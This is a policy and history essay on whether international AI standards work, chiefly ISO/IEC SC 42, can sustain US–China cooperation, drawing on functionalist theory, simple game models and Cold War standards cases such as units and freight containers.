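# Technical standards bodies as a low-politics channel for US–China cooperation on AI

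## What AI standards bodies are and why they are proposed as a US–China channel

Engineers from the United States and China work together in international committees to write technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI), while their governments compete over the same technology. The main committee is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the Geneva-based organisations ISO and IEC. Some analysts think this work can remain a channel for cooperation when political relations are bad, because it deals with definitions and test methods and rarely concerns presidents or defence ministries.

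### How a voluntary document gains force

A technical standard is a published document, usually voluntary, that sets out terms, requirements, test methods or guidance for common use. Standards bodies develop these documents by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, but not necessarily unanimity. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, give the example of shipping containers. Containers share standard dimensions, so dockworkers anywhere can stack, lift and load them onto ships. When the ISO committee on containers could not agree, it published several options and left the choice to the market.

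AI standards rarely work like that. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, notes that AI systems often run without any shared interface. AI standards therefore mostly set vocabulary, management procedures and ways of measuring performance. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines basic AI concepts and terms. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, and auditors can certify that a company meets it.

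*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon 2019) distinguishes standards that firms follow out of self-interest from those that need outside enforcement. A telephone is worth more when it can call other makers' telephones, so once most manufacturers follow one design, each does best by following it too. Game theorists call this a coordination game. A pollution standard creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm saves money by ignoring the standard whatever the others do. Firms therefore comply only if an outside party rewards compliance or punishes neglect. Many AI safety standards would probably resemble pollution standards, since the developer pays for careful testing and much of the benefit goes to other people.

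Costly standards like these can still spread. In 2017, firms in 171 countries held over 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. They paid because a certificate improved their standing with regulators. Cihon adds that ISO 14001 has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

Much of the pressure to comply with standards comes through contracts. Multinational companies can require their suppliers to follow a standard, and compliance can lower a firm's insurance premiums or protect it in a lawsuit. Governments also impose standards through their purchasing. A US Defense Department project manager who chooses to apply a software engineering standard cites it in the request for proposals, writes it into the contract and judges the contractor's work against it.

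Legislators can go further and give a standard legal effect. The European Union's AI Act relies on "harmonised standards", which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC develop at the European Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law, though it may show compliance in other ways. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt ISO/IEC texts, and according to NIST, their AI committee had adopted some by June 2024. A definition that American and Chinese experts agree on in SC 42 can therefore come to have legal effect in Europe.

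Trade law provides a weaker incentive to use international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member states, including the United States and China, to use international standards in their regulations where suitable ones exist. Cihon notes that few disputes under the agreement have been successfully resolved, and that it covers products and their related processes but not basic AI research. Cihon also notes that a government may depart from an international standard when an urgent national security problem arises, provided it notifies the WTO and justifies the decision. A state that comes to regard AI as a security matter could use this exception.

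### Who belongs to which body

Each member country of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) takes part through one national body, which casts its vote. Governments designate these bodies, as Kerry (2024) explains in *Small yards, big tents*, but some are state agencies and others are independent. The American body, ANSI (the American National Standards Institute), is an independent nonprofit, while China's, SAC (the Standardization Administration of China), is a state agency. In both countries, industry supplies much of the expertise.

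IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association whose best-known standards cover Ethernet and Wi-Fi. Individuals and companies take part directly rather than through national delegations. In 2016, before SC 42 existed, IEEE began its P7000 series on ethical questions raised by autonomous and intelligent systems. Cihon still expected SC 42 to matter more in the long run, because he found government regulations that mandate ISO standards but none that mandate IEEE standards.

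The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for information and communication technologies. Its members are governments, so state interests bear more directly on the drafting of standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise write that press reports of Chinese participants voting as a bloc tend to concern bodies whose members are governments, and they regard such episodes as exceptions in standards work as a whole.

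SC 42 is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee for information technology that ISO and IEC set up in 1987. JTC 1 voted to create it at a plenary in Vladivostok, and New America's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* dates its establishment to October 2017. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. ANSI runs the secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab, who comes from the American national body, as chair until the end of 2027.

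Chinese experts also hold posts in SC 42. In November 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed Ning Sun of China as convener, or chair, of one of SC 42's own five working groups, alongside conveners from Canada, the United States, Ireland and Japan. China has a national committee that mirrors SC 42, with its secretariat at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (SESEC, *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025*, 2025). The institute belongs to the industry ministry. SC 42 therefore brings together delegates from a private American system and a state-led Chinese one, and later stages of the work, from drafting to the national vote, have to accommodate both.

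By June 2024, SC 42 had published 28 documents and had 33 more in progress. Many dealt with concepts and governance. NIST counted only three of the published documents as focused on measurement.

### Low politics and the pull of security

Scholars of international relations use "low politics" for trade, technical and administrative matters that officials and specialists handle below the level of leaders. War and national security are "high politics". An issue can move from low to high politics through "securitization", in which people come to treat it as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures, such as a ban on trade or contact. The reverse is called "desecuritization". Once an issue is securitized, compromise becomes hard to defend at home because a concession looks like help to an adversary.

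AI has moved a good way in that direction. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that governments that see AI as a security matter could put national defence ahead of "global integration or standards harmonization". Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how Washington's foreign policy establishment also began to see standards as a new arena for competition with China in about 2019. *The Silent Struggle*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, calls for American leadership in standards so that AI will "embody American values and safeguard U.S. interests".

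A channel outside this kind of politics has practical attractions for people who want the two countries to cooperate. It doesn't need a summit to start or restart it, and it brings together people with comparable jobs, which diplomacy does not always do. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the talks veered into politics and trade.

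### The case for standards as common ground

Cihon made an early version of the argument, writing that international standards give possible competitors "a shared governance framework from which to build further agreement". His precedent was the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to a framework. The Montreal Protocol later turned that framework into obligations that governments adopted and enforced worldwide. A shared definition or measurement of AI risk might likewise make a firmer agreement possible later. The precedent is imperfect, since states negotiated both ozone agreements as treaties.

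ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, gives a more commercial reason in *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023). Chinese firms that help write international standards have more reason to use them instead of purely Chinese ones, and products from China then work with products from elsewhere. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported a similar view from the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Nand Mulchandani, who considers uniform industry standards critical for AI to scale effectively (Zhu, *Calls grow for cooperation on AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

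Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit proposal for US–China standards talks in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They used 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to compare how the two sides understood each risk and remedy. They found strong overlap on reliability, and moderate overlap on robustness and on adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They therefore recommend a series of standards discussions, in ISO or a new forum, that would focus on commercial product safety and be confined to "issues unrelated to national security considerations of AI systems". Their American evidence relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the overlap they found reflects the US position as of 2024.

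Others value the contact between experts more than the standards themselves. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the Cold War, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union a technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It concludes that "a track record of engagement between subject matter experts" can be critical to later cooperation; the lack of one hindered similar sharing with China and Pakistan. In its 2024 plan, NIST likewise expected standards work to build relationships that could become "the foundation of future business collaborations or diplomatic exchanges". However, NIST wrote the plan under the Biden order, and the plan's mandate ended when that order was revoked.

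Chinese scholars have also asked for modest topics. In *China US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter article on the intergovernmental talks the two presidents agreed to in May 2026, one scholar calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She prefers narrow subjects such as terminology and risk frameworks. SC 42 has published standards on both.

### Four claims to test

The proposal combines four claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

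1. Contact continues when relations worsen. There is good evidence of this for research. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, counts twelve rounds of an AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019, through a trade war and two changes of US administration. But private foundations pay for that dialogue. Many standards experts work for companies that must obey export controls, so the research record cannot stand in for a record of attendance and joint drafting in standards bodies.

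2. The work stays technical. Standards committees generally expect members to argue from technical reasoning. Cihon, though he favours the channel, concedes that technical reasoning can support several versions of the same standard, each with different winners. He names shipping containers and 5G mobile networks as cases where the stakes made standards political. Disagreement over money is normal in this work and does not by itself refute the claim. It fails if rivalry between the two states decides who may take part or what a text contains.

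3. It yields agreement that both sides use. Publication proves little here. Most standards bodies do not track what becomes of their standards, and NIST calls sales, downloads and national adoption "at best loose proxies" for real use. In 2021 China's government called for 85 percent alignment between domestic and international standards, a goal that Sheehan and Feldgoise consider unrealistic for the foreseeable future. Better evidence would be companies in both countries that test or manage their systems according to the same text.

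4. It can reach catastrophic risk: mass harm from AI, for example through biological or cyber weapons or loss of human control. Cihon hoped that standards could carry safety practices into advanced AI research, but he found no precedent for standards that govern fundamental research. Nor is SC 42 the only possible venue. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groupings of countries that might set safety standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One resembles SC 42's broad membership, and another aims specifically at consensus between the United States and China.

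The claim that standards work stays technical is in tension with the claim that it can address catastrophic risk. Siddiqui and colleagues propose keeping national security out of standards talks to protect them, and leaving dangerous capabilities to a dialogue between governments. Yet the US government's standards efforts have moved towards cybersecurity and alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* explains that officials recognise that catastrophic harm in these areas could undermine national security.

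Sharing test methods carries a further risk. RAND points out that a test of whether a model can help with offensive hacking could also help a developer train that ability into a model. RAND therefore considers risk management and incident reporting safer subjects for talks with China than technical safety methods. SC 42 already works on risk management. Addressing catastrophic risk would also require agreement on how to test the most capable models, where the security objection is strongest.

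## Theories of why technical cooperation might outlast political rivalry

*A Working Peace System* (1943), David Mitrany's essay on how to organise the world after the Second World War, set out the idea that specialists can keep working together while their governments quarrel. Many planners at the time wanted a stronger League of Nations or a federation of states. Mitrany distrusted both, because governments would have to agree on a political constitution before their citizens had seen any benefit.

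### Mitrany and the common task

Mitrany's alternative, known as functionalism, starts from needs that no state can meet alone. Governments give each need to a separate agency with only the powers and members its task requires, so no government has to surrender its sovereignty in a single act. Railways might need a continental organisation, while aviation and broadcasting need global ones. Specialists run these agencies, and people come to rely on their services, which makes it harder for a government to withdraw and easier to hand over another task. In time, so many agencies connect the states that a war between them would wreck services everyone uses.

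If Mitrany was right, American and Chinese engineers will keep writing AI standards together as long as firms in both countries need common terms and tests, whatever their presidents do. The contrast with climate diplomacy gives this some support. According to China Focus, US–China climate cooperation depended on presidents and their envoys, and it shrank when Washington withdrew its sponsorship in Trump's first term. AI research contacts never had that sponsorship, so they were not vulnerable to its withdrawal.

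SC 42 matches only the early part of Mitrany's argument. It has a narrow task and specialists to do it, but no authority over anyone, and it runs no service. Few people in either country would notice if it stopped meeting. A government that pulled out would annoy some of its own companies, but that is a much weaker deterrent than losing a shared railway.

*A Working Peace System* has also drawn criticism for its view of politics. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French reassessment, argues that Mitrany put too much faith in common needs and ended up implying that experts can settle political conflicts by debate. The political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opens a special journal issue on experts in world politics, reviews early studies of how governments coordinated policy in technical fields. The studies found that governments guarded their autonomy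 there as closely as in security. Governments became less willing to coordinate as they noticed the political drawbacks, and many foreign ministries resisted technical ministries that took on their responsibilities. Haas concluded that, contrary to Mitrany's hopes, the results differed little from those of ordinary high politics.

The three studies behind that verdict were published between 1972 and 1974, and a voluntary standard requires less of a government than a joint technology programme does. The verdict is therefore not conclusive for SC 42, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the subcommittee's work stays out of politics because it is technical.

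### Ernst Haas and spillover

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, agreed that cooperation could begin with economic and welfare tasks, but he doubted that it would spread unless someone pushed for it. He developed this view, called neofunctionalism, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), about the European Coal and Steel Community, and *Beyond the Nation State* (1964), about the International Labour Organization (ILO). Its central concept is "spillover," in which cooperation in one field creates reasons to cooperate in the next. For example, a common market in coal and steel works badly if each member sets its own freight rates, so the members have a reason to coordinate transport as well.

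Ruggie and three co-authors (2008), in a new introduction to *Beyond the Nation State*, divide the process into steps. Political leaders adopt a new goal, as they did with Jean Monnet's plan to link post-war France and Germany. New procedures then draw political elites into the project and into neighbouring fields. The international organisation's staff promote the idea, monitor members and extract further commitments. Finally, the staff and non-state groups draw on supporters nobody expected at the start. Loyalties shift during this process because people look to whichever body performs the task they depend on.

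In AI standards, spillover would run from agreed terms to shared tests, and from tests to certification. A test result means little until both sides define the tested property the same way. SC 42 published its vocabulary before its certifiable management system standard, but that order doesn't show that the first led to the second.

The step that depends on international staff is harder to find in SC 42, which has no independent staff because ANSI runs its secretariat. In later work, Ernst Haas identified what helps an international organisation to learn and expand: an active executive head, a budget that members do not control, professional staff, openness to outside advice, and no major political division among the members. There is such a division between the United States and China.

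Ernst Haas's study of the International Labour Organization (ILO) is probably a better guide to SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI standards, than his study of coal and steel. The ILO brought together governments, employers and unions, and Haas found that it built up a meaningful body of labour law. But it could not overcome the politics of its member governments. Its constituencies shared neither an ideology nor material interests, so they agreed only on what Robert Cox called the "lowest common denominator of neutral technical services", and cooperation survived because it stayed within those limits. On that precedent, SC 42 would keep producing vocabularies and management guidance and would avoid whatever divides the US and Chinese governments.

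Stanley Hoffmann of Harvard raised the best-known objection to spillover. He argued that success in the low politics of economic coordination would have little or no effect on high politics, citing the French government's insistence on sovereignty under Charles de Gaulle as evidence. Ernst Haas replied that the two domains were not so separate and that European integration would extend from one into the other. But Ruggie and colleagues point out that Haas was reluctant to call the process irreversible, because he knew that outside shocks, new leaders or outbursts of nationalism could stop it.

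Ernst Haas grew more doubtful about theories of regional integration, and in *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976) he wrote that they were becoming obsolete because governments no longer behaved as three of their assumptions required. Theorists had assumed that integration would end in a definable set of institutions, that governments would put regional partners ahead of outsiders when the two conflicted, and that decisions would proceed in small, loosely connected steps. The second assumption fits a US–China channel least well. The United States has other partners it is closer to than China when loyalties conflict, and the two countries share little of the geography, culture and history that make spillover easier within a region.

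Neofunctionalists also disagreed over whether spillover requires an issue to be kept out of politics or brought into it (Niemann and Schmitter 2009). SC 42's obscurity is an asset if spillover depends on keeping issues out of politics. But if it requires public attention and organised supporters, a committee that nobody argues about may last for decades without leading to anything further.

### Peter Haas and communities of experts

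Peter Haas, who is Ernst Haas's son, moved the focus from organisations to the experts whom governments consult. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share four things:

1. principled beliefs, which give them a value-based reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field and what various policies would do about them;
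3. notions of validity, meaning their own criteria for weighing evidence;
4. a common policy enterprise, meaning practices that they direct at a set of problems, presumably because they think human welfare will benefit.

The causal chain begins when governments are uncertain, either because they depend on one another's choices or because they can only partly estimate what their own choices will lead to. Often only a crisis makes leaders admit this and turn to specialists. By explaining how the problem works, the specialists can change what leaders think their country's interests are. If the specialists then gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes part of routine policy. Governments that take advice from the same community begin to act alike. This cooperation can continue after the balance of power that supported it has shifted, which is why the theory appeals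 to people who hope for a durable channel between Washington and Beijing.

There is plenty of uncertainty about AI, but it is less clear that AI standards experts form an epistemic community. They come closest on notions of validity, since computer scientists in both countries use much the same methods to judge claims about a model's accuracy. But much of SC 42's work concerns concepts and governance, where experiments can rarely be used to choose between two drafts. The evidence on causal beliefs is indirect, since the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues compared may not reflect what committee engineers think.

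Standards committees fit the idea of an epistemic community least well on shared values and common purpose. Peter Haas argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. In disputes over whaling, he separated the scientists who study whales from the managers of the whaling industry and from environmental campaigners. An engineer whose employer sells the product under discussion has good reason to stay in the debate, as an interest group would. Haas added that collaboration across borders "in the absence of material interests" would strongly suggest a transnational epistemic community. Standards committees seldom meet that condition, because many of their experts work for competing firms.

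By Peter Haas's criteria, these experts look more like a profession, whose members share knowledge and methods but not a political purpose. But the boundary may be looser than his definition suggests. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits American arms control experts with a key role in creating the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control during the Cold War, and finds that they were several factions with common ground against their rivals. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) argues that researchers have focused too narrowly on scientists, so auditors and lawyers need not be excluded. Haas also allowed that part of a profession could qualify, and gave Keynesian economists as an example. In SC 42, the most likely candidates are experts from universities and public laboratories who care about testing and have no product to defend.

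A genuine community can still fail to change policy. Leaders sometimes consult experts to justify what they already want, then blame them if the policy fails. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts are split, politics tends to decide the outcome. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry's study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War indicated that experts could agree only in areas removed from political dispute. The more governments treat AI as a security matter, the fewer such areas remain.

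Experts also need a way to influence their governments, and the two countries offer different ones. China Focus criticizes the lack of a mechanism for bringing the AI glossary written in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue into NIST's standards work. Chinese institutions tend to have closer ties to the state, which gives their experts more influence at home but leaves Western colleagues unsure whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent or official view.

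### The fight over whose standard to adopt

These theories mostly concern how states come to recognize a shared problem. States that recognize one can still fight over how to solve it, because several solutions would work and each distributes the gains differently. Stephen Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, found this pattern in telecommunications, broadcasting and the allocation of radio frequencies, where the parties disagreed over which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

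Suppose the United States has drafted standard A for testing an AI system and China has drafted standard B. Each prefers its own, but both would rather share a standard than have none in common. The table shows payoffs invented for illustration, with the American payoff first and the Chinese second.

| | China uses A | China uses B |
|---|---|---|
| United States uses A | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| United States uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

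If each country keeps its own draft, each gets a payoff of 1. Either common standard is better for both. Once both use A, neither has a reason to leave, because China's payoff would fall from 2 to 1 and the United States' from 3 to 0. The same is true of B, with the two countries' payoffs reversed. A common standard therefore needs no inspectors or penalties to hold, and this part of the case for standards bodies as a channel is sound.

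Agreeing on a standard is difficult because engineers can show that both proposals work, but no test can show whether America or China should gain more. The two sides can blend their drafts, allow both methods, or trade a win on this standard for a loss on the next. Otherwise, the outcome will probably depend on which country has more power.

Krasner described several ways a powerful state can get the standard it prefers. It can control who takes part. It can move first. If American firms have already built one standard into their products and persuaded their customers to use it, China's best remaining choice is to adopt the same one. It can also change the other state's incentives by linking the standard to something else, such as access to its market. In a committee, the side whose text becomes the working draft has some of the advantage of moving first, since everyone else must then argue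 for changes.

His cases also suggest when agreement is likely. Governments created no international regime for cross-border radio broadcasting or for satellite observation of the earth, where power was lopsided and they disagreed about basic principles. They created regimes for radio frequencies and telecommunications, where no state could get what it wanted alone, and changed the rules as power shifted. AI standards fall in between. Neither the United States nor China can dictate to the other, but separate standards do less harm to an AI system that runs without a shared interface than to a telephone.

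The agreement in the table holds only while going alone is worth less (1) than accepting the rival's text (2). The value of going alone could rise if a government came to see reliance on the rival's standard as a security risk, or if its home market grew big enough to support a separate one. If it rises to 2.5 for both countries, China will abandon A and the United States will abandon B, because each will do best with its own standard whatever the other chooses. In this model, securitization can end technical cooperation even if the engineering stays the same and no one interferes in a technical argument.

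Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), attribute success in international standard-setting to domestic institutions. ISO and IEC accept one position per country, so firms do best where a domestic system informs them of proposals early and presents a single national position. Much of Europe had such a system for product standards, while the United States had hundreds of competing standards developers and American firms tended to learn of proposals late. The pattern reversed in accounting rules, where the United States had a single strong standard-setter and Europe was fragmented. Büthe and Mattli supported the argument with surveys of American and European firms.

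On this reasoning, China's centralised system should serve it well in SC 42. But the evidence comes from American and European firms, and a state-led hierarchy might be better at passing orders down than technical knowledge up. Still, a text may favour one country because of how that country organises its delegates, even if nobody in the room is thinking about rivalry.

### Why restraint is a different game

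Restraint on dangerous AI has a different incentive structure. Suppose each government can either hold back a model until it passes demanding safety tests or race ahead without them. Each would most like to race while the other waits, and fears the opposite.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between states, the same structure that Cihon sees behind pollution standards. If China shows restraint, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. Each side would gain by breaking a promise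 of restraint, whereas a country that breaks the agreement in the standards game hurts itself.

Repeated interaction can make restraint worthwhile. With these payoffs, if each side would answer a breach by racing permanently, restraint is worthwhile for a government that values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But each side must be able to detect a breach in time, and there must be a next round. A state that expected one breakthrough to give it a lasting lead might not care about later rounds. An agreed test could help with detection if inspectors could apply it to the rival's models, but a voluntary standard gives nobody the right to inspect them.

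The payoffs also depend on what governments believe about the technology. The 4 for racing alone assumes that the winner can control what it builds. If leaders in both countries became convinced that an unsafe model would also endanger its maker, that 4 might fall to 2. Restraint would then be the best reply to restraint, but racing would still be the best reply to racing, so each side would need confidence that the other would hold back. China Focus makes a version of this argument when it says that a misaligned system built in San Francisco also threatens users in Shanghai. Experts can matter a great deal here because they would be changing a causal belief, but agreement on AI vocabulary is little evidence of whether leaders would accept that belief.

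### Could contact change what states want?

The tables treat each government's preferences as fixed, which a functionalist would dispute. Ernst Haas used to say that the national interest "doesn't grow on trees," meaning that people construct it while uncertain and under pressure from particular groups. Engineers who meet for years may discover that part of their disagreement was a misunderstanding. Firms that build products around a common standard gain a reason to keep it. Officials who know their counterparts may see less danger in depending on a jointly written standard. These changes would narrow the gap between 3 and 2 in the standards table, or reduce the value of going alone.

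The reply is plausible, but its supporters can too easily claim success for it. Continued attendance doesn't show that preferences have changed, since two governments with fixed preferences would also keep attending a committee that serves them. An agreed text doesn't show it either, because both countries gain from A in the first table even if neither has learned anything.

Better evidence would come from the approach Peter Haas and his contributors took, which was to compare policymakers' beliefs over time in one country, and to compare countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. For AI standards, researchers could read the comments that national bodies submit on successive drafts and look for a delegation that gave up a position without getting anything in return, even though its companies' commercial interests had not changed. They could then check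 whether ministries at home later adopted the committee's reasoning in their own rules, and whether officials with experience of the committee came to think differently from colleagues without it. The most convincing case would be a government that kept to a joint text after a separate one had become more profitable.

Selection complicates any such test. Companies and ministries may send people who already enjoy working with foreigners, so a survey that found friendly attitudes among SC 42 delegates would be weak evidence that committee work had produced them. Researchers would need to know what the delegates thought before their first committee meeting.

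## What happened in standards and measurement bodies during the Cold War

American and Soviet engineers worked in the same standards bodies from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Most of this work went on quietly, but the attempt to choose a single colour television system for Europe failed.

### Moscow joins ISO

ISO grew out of a wartime committee that coordinated standards among the Allies. Yates and Murphy (2007), in *Coordinating International Standards*, reconstruct the founding talks from the minutes. The Soviet Union sent observers to only the last day of the first planning conference, in New York in October 1945. The Soviet government then decided to take part in all important international technical meetings, and it sent a delegation to the next conference, in Paris in July 1946.

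The Soviet Union's demands were mostly about status. It wanted Russian to rank equally with English and French, and it wanted five powers to hold permanent seats on ISO's council, as they did on the UN Security Council. When the Paris meeting did not accept the language demand, the Soviet delegates asked the French and the Americans to stay behind. The three delegations agreed that Russian would be an official language if the Soviet Union did its own translating and publishing. The five powers, which included Nationalist China, got fixed seats on the council for five years, after which they would rotate like the other members.

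The other members gave up little in either compromise. In the same period the Soviet Union withdrew from the talks on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and it later dismissed such institutions as "branches of Wall Street". Yates and Murphy find it a little surprising that the private-sector leaders who ran the ISO talks accommodated Moscow more easily than government negotiators did. One likely reason is that ISO required less of its members. IMF membership brought obligations over currency and economic data, while until 1971 ISO published only "Recommendations", which countries could ignore.

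Willy Kuert, a Swiss delegate to ISO's founding conference in London in October 1946, found the Soviet delegates reasonable and friendly, though he had heard that nobody could talk to the Russians about anything. But every evening embassy staff collected them before they could have any contact with the other delegates. Kuert was recalling a single conference fifty years later, in ISO's book of interviews, *Friendship among Equals* (1997). Still, his story counts against the expectation that committee work builds personal trust, because the Soviet state let its delegates attend the meetings but kept them from befriending the others.

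### How much the Soviet Union took part

Soviet participation outlasted several crises. Moscow hosted ISO meetings on containers and on developing countries in 1967, and the first meeting of ISO's committee on standards information in 1968. *An Update of U.S. Participation in International Standards Activities* (Cooke, 1989) gives the best figures, which come from the very end of the Cold War. It counts the committee secretariats and working group conveners that each national body provided.

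| Posts in 1989 | Total | Soviet Union | United States | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO technical committees | 166 | 11 | 17 | 27 |
| ISO subcommittees | 619 | 33 | 64 | 113 |
| ISO working groups | 1,588 | 12 | 210 | 297 |
| IEC committees and subcommittees | 197 | 9 | 32 | 25 |
| JTC 1 subcommittees and working groups | 87 | 0 | 24 | 8 |

The Soviet Union was not far behind the United States in posts on full committees, but in the working groups, where experts discuss the details of a text, it had 12 posts to the Americans' 210. Raymond Frontard, who once headed the French standards body, used to tell ISO's council that the "real ISO" was a working group somewhere in Canberra or Oslo, because its words would last for years. If he was right, the Soviet Union led little of the work that mattered, although the figures leave out Soviet experts who attended without holding a post.

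Low participation did not necessarily have political causes, since American industry was often absent too. In *A Review of U.S. Participation in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)*, DeVaux (2000) quotes a US commerce official who warned in 1964 that the country might be losing valuable trade because of this absence. Western European countries held about two thirds of ISO's secretariats in 1989.

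The Soviet committees dealt mainly with heavy industry and raw materials, such as plain bearings, sawn timber, and manganese and chromium ores. The Soviet Union also ran the IEC committee on nuclear instrumentation, which was closer to a sensitive field. But neither the Soviet Union nor any of its allies held a post in JTC 1, the information technology committee that later created SC 42. The Cold War therefore offers almost no precedent for two rivals jointly leading standards work in computing.

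### Agreement on units

Cooperation on measurement began before the Soviet Union existed. Seventeen states, including Russia and the United States, signed the Metre Convention in Paris in 1875 and set up an international bureau of weights and measures. The Soviet Union remained a member throughout the Cold War. *IBWM work for improving international standards* (Obukhov, 1977) described the bureau's work for readers of a Soviet measurement journal.

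In 1960 the convention's General Conference adopted the SI, the modern metric system. One obstacle had been a dispute over angles. An angle in radians is the length of an arc divided by the radius of its circle. An arc of 2 metres on a circle with a radius of 1 metre gives 2 m ÷ 1 m = 2, and the metres cancel. Some specialists therefore considered the radian a derived unit, which follows from the unit of length. Others wanted angle to be a base quantity, like length or time. The formula "arc = radius × angle" would then no longer balance, since one side would be a length and the other a length multiplied by an angle. Physicists would have to add a correcting constant to this formula and many others.

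Neither camp gave way, so Jan de Boer, a leading member of one of the bureau's advisory committees, invented a category of "supplementary units" and left open which kind they were. That was enough to get the SI adopted. In 1978 four Swedish delegates to ISO's committee on units signed a proposal on the back of a restaurant bill to call them derived units, and the committee accepted it unanimously the next day. The General Conference confirmed the change in 1995. Anders Thor, the committee's later secretary, admits that the change made very little practical difference.

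Thor's account describes a split over measurement between the metric countries of continental Europe and the "inch" countries, Britain and the United States, but no division between East and West. When a Chinese delegate to the 1945 New York conference suggested a way to handle both systems, the British delegate said his country would not take part in any such discussion.

ISO's committee on units could not reach agreement in its plenary meetings. Its Danish secretary, Vibeke Simonsgaard, therefore broke ISO's rules by setting up a secret advisory panel of five or six leading scientists to work out the proposals first. The committee then agreed on consistent texts, but most countries were left out of the early discussion.

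The two blocs had little to compete over in defining units, because a shared definition of the metre gives neither side an advantage. The same definition is equally useful for designing missiles and building bridges, so both superpowers could agree on units in 1960 and still use them in the arms race.

### Freight containers

Containers were a harder test because money was at stake. The ISO committee on containers, TC 104, grew out of an American proposal, and the United States submitted its national standard as the first working document. Vince Grey, an American engineer who was the committee's secretary and later its chairman, told the story for ISO's book.

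In 1965 the committee met in The Hague and argued over the corner fitting, the part that cranes use to lift a container and crews use to fasten it down. To test it, the delegates had to agree how hard railway wagons hit one another when a train is assembled. This varied by country, because American couplers absorbed some of the shock and many others did not. After the delegates agreed on the test loads, engineers in Detroit applied them to the American fitting, and it failed. A small group that included senior company executives designed a stronger one, which the committee adopted. The American delegation had a lot of money behind its design, but it accepted the result of a test it had helped choose.

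Tests could not settle which container sizes to standardize. The Americans proposed new containers 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet long. The metric countries wanted to keep sizes that European railways already used, and the Soviet delegates wanted Eastern European ones. The committee included all three sets in the standard, as Series 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Buyers ordered only Series 1, and several meetings later the committee dropped the other two, which Grey calls "a most tactful way to let something like that happen".

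Leaving the choice to the market was tactful, but it favoured the American container sizes because the buyers were mostly Western companies. The Soviet Union could accept this because the standard was voluntary and its railways did not have to scrap their own containers.

At a meeting in Moscow in 1967, the committee completed the set of documents that buyers needed, and orders rose quickly. That same year, the shipping company Sea-Land began carrying American military supplies to Vietnam in containers. The committee's work went ahead even though the technology had a military use. Container dimensions were not secret, and knowing them did not give one army an advantage over another.

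### The failure over colour television

In the 1960s European broadcasters needed a way to transmit colour television, and governments hoped to agree on one system for the whole continent. The discussions took place in the International Radio Consultative Committee (CCIR, from its French initials), part of the ITU. There were three main candidate systems, all of which worked.

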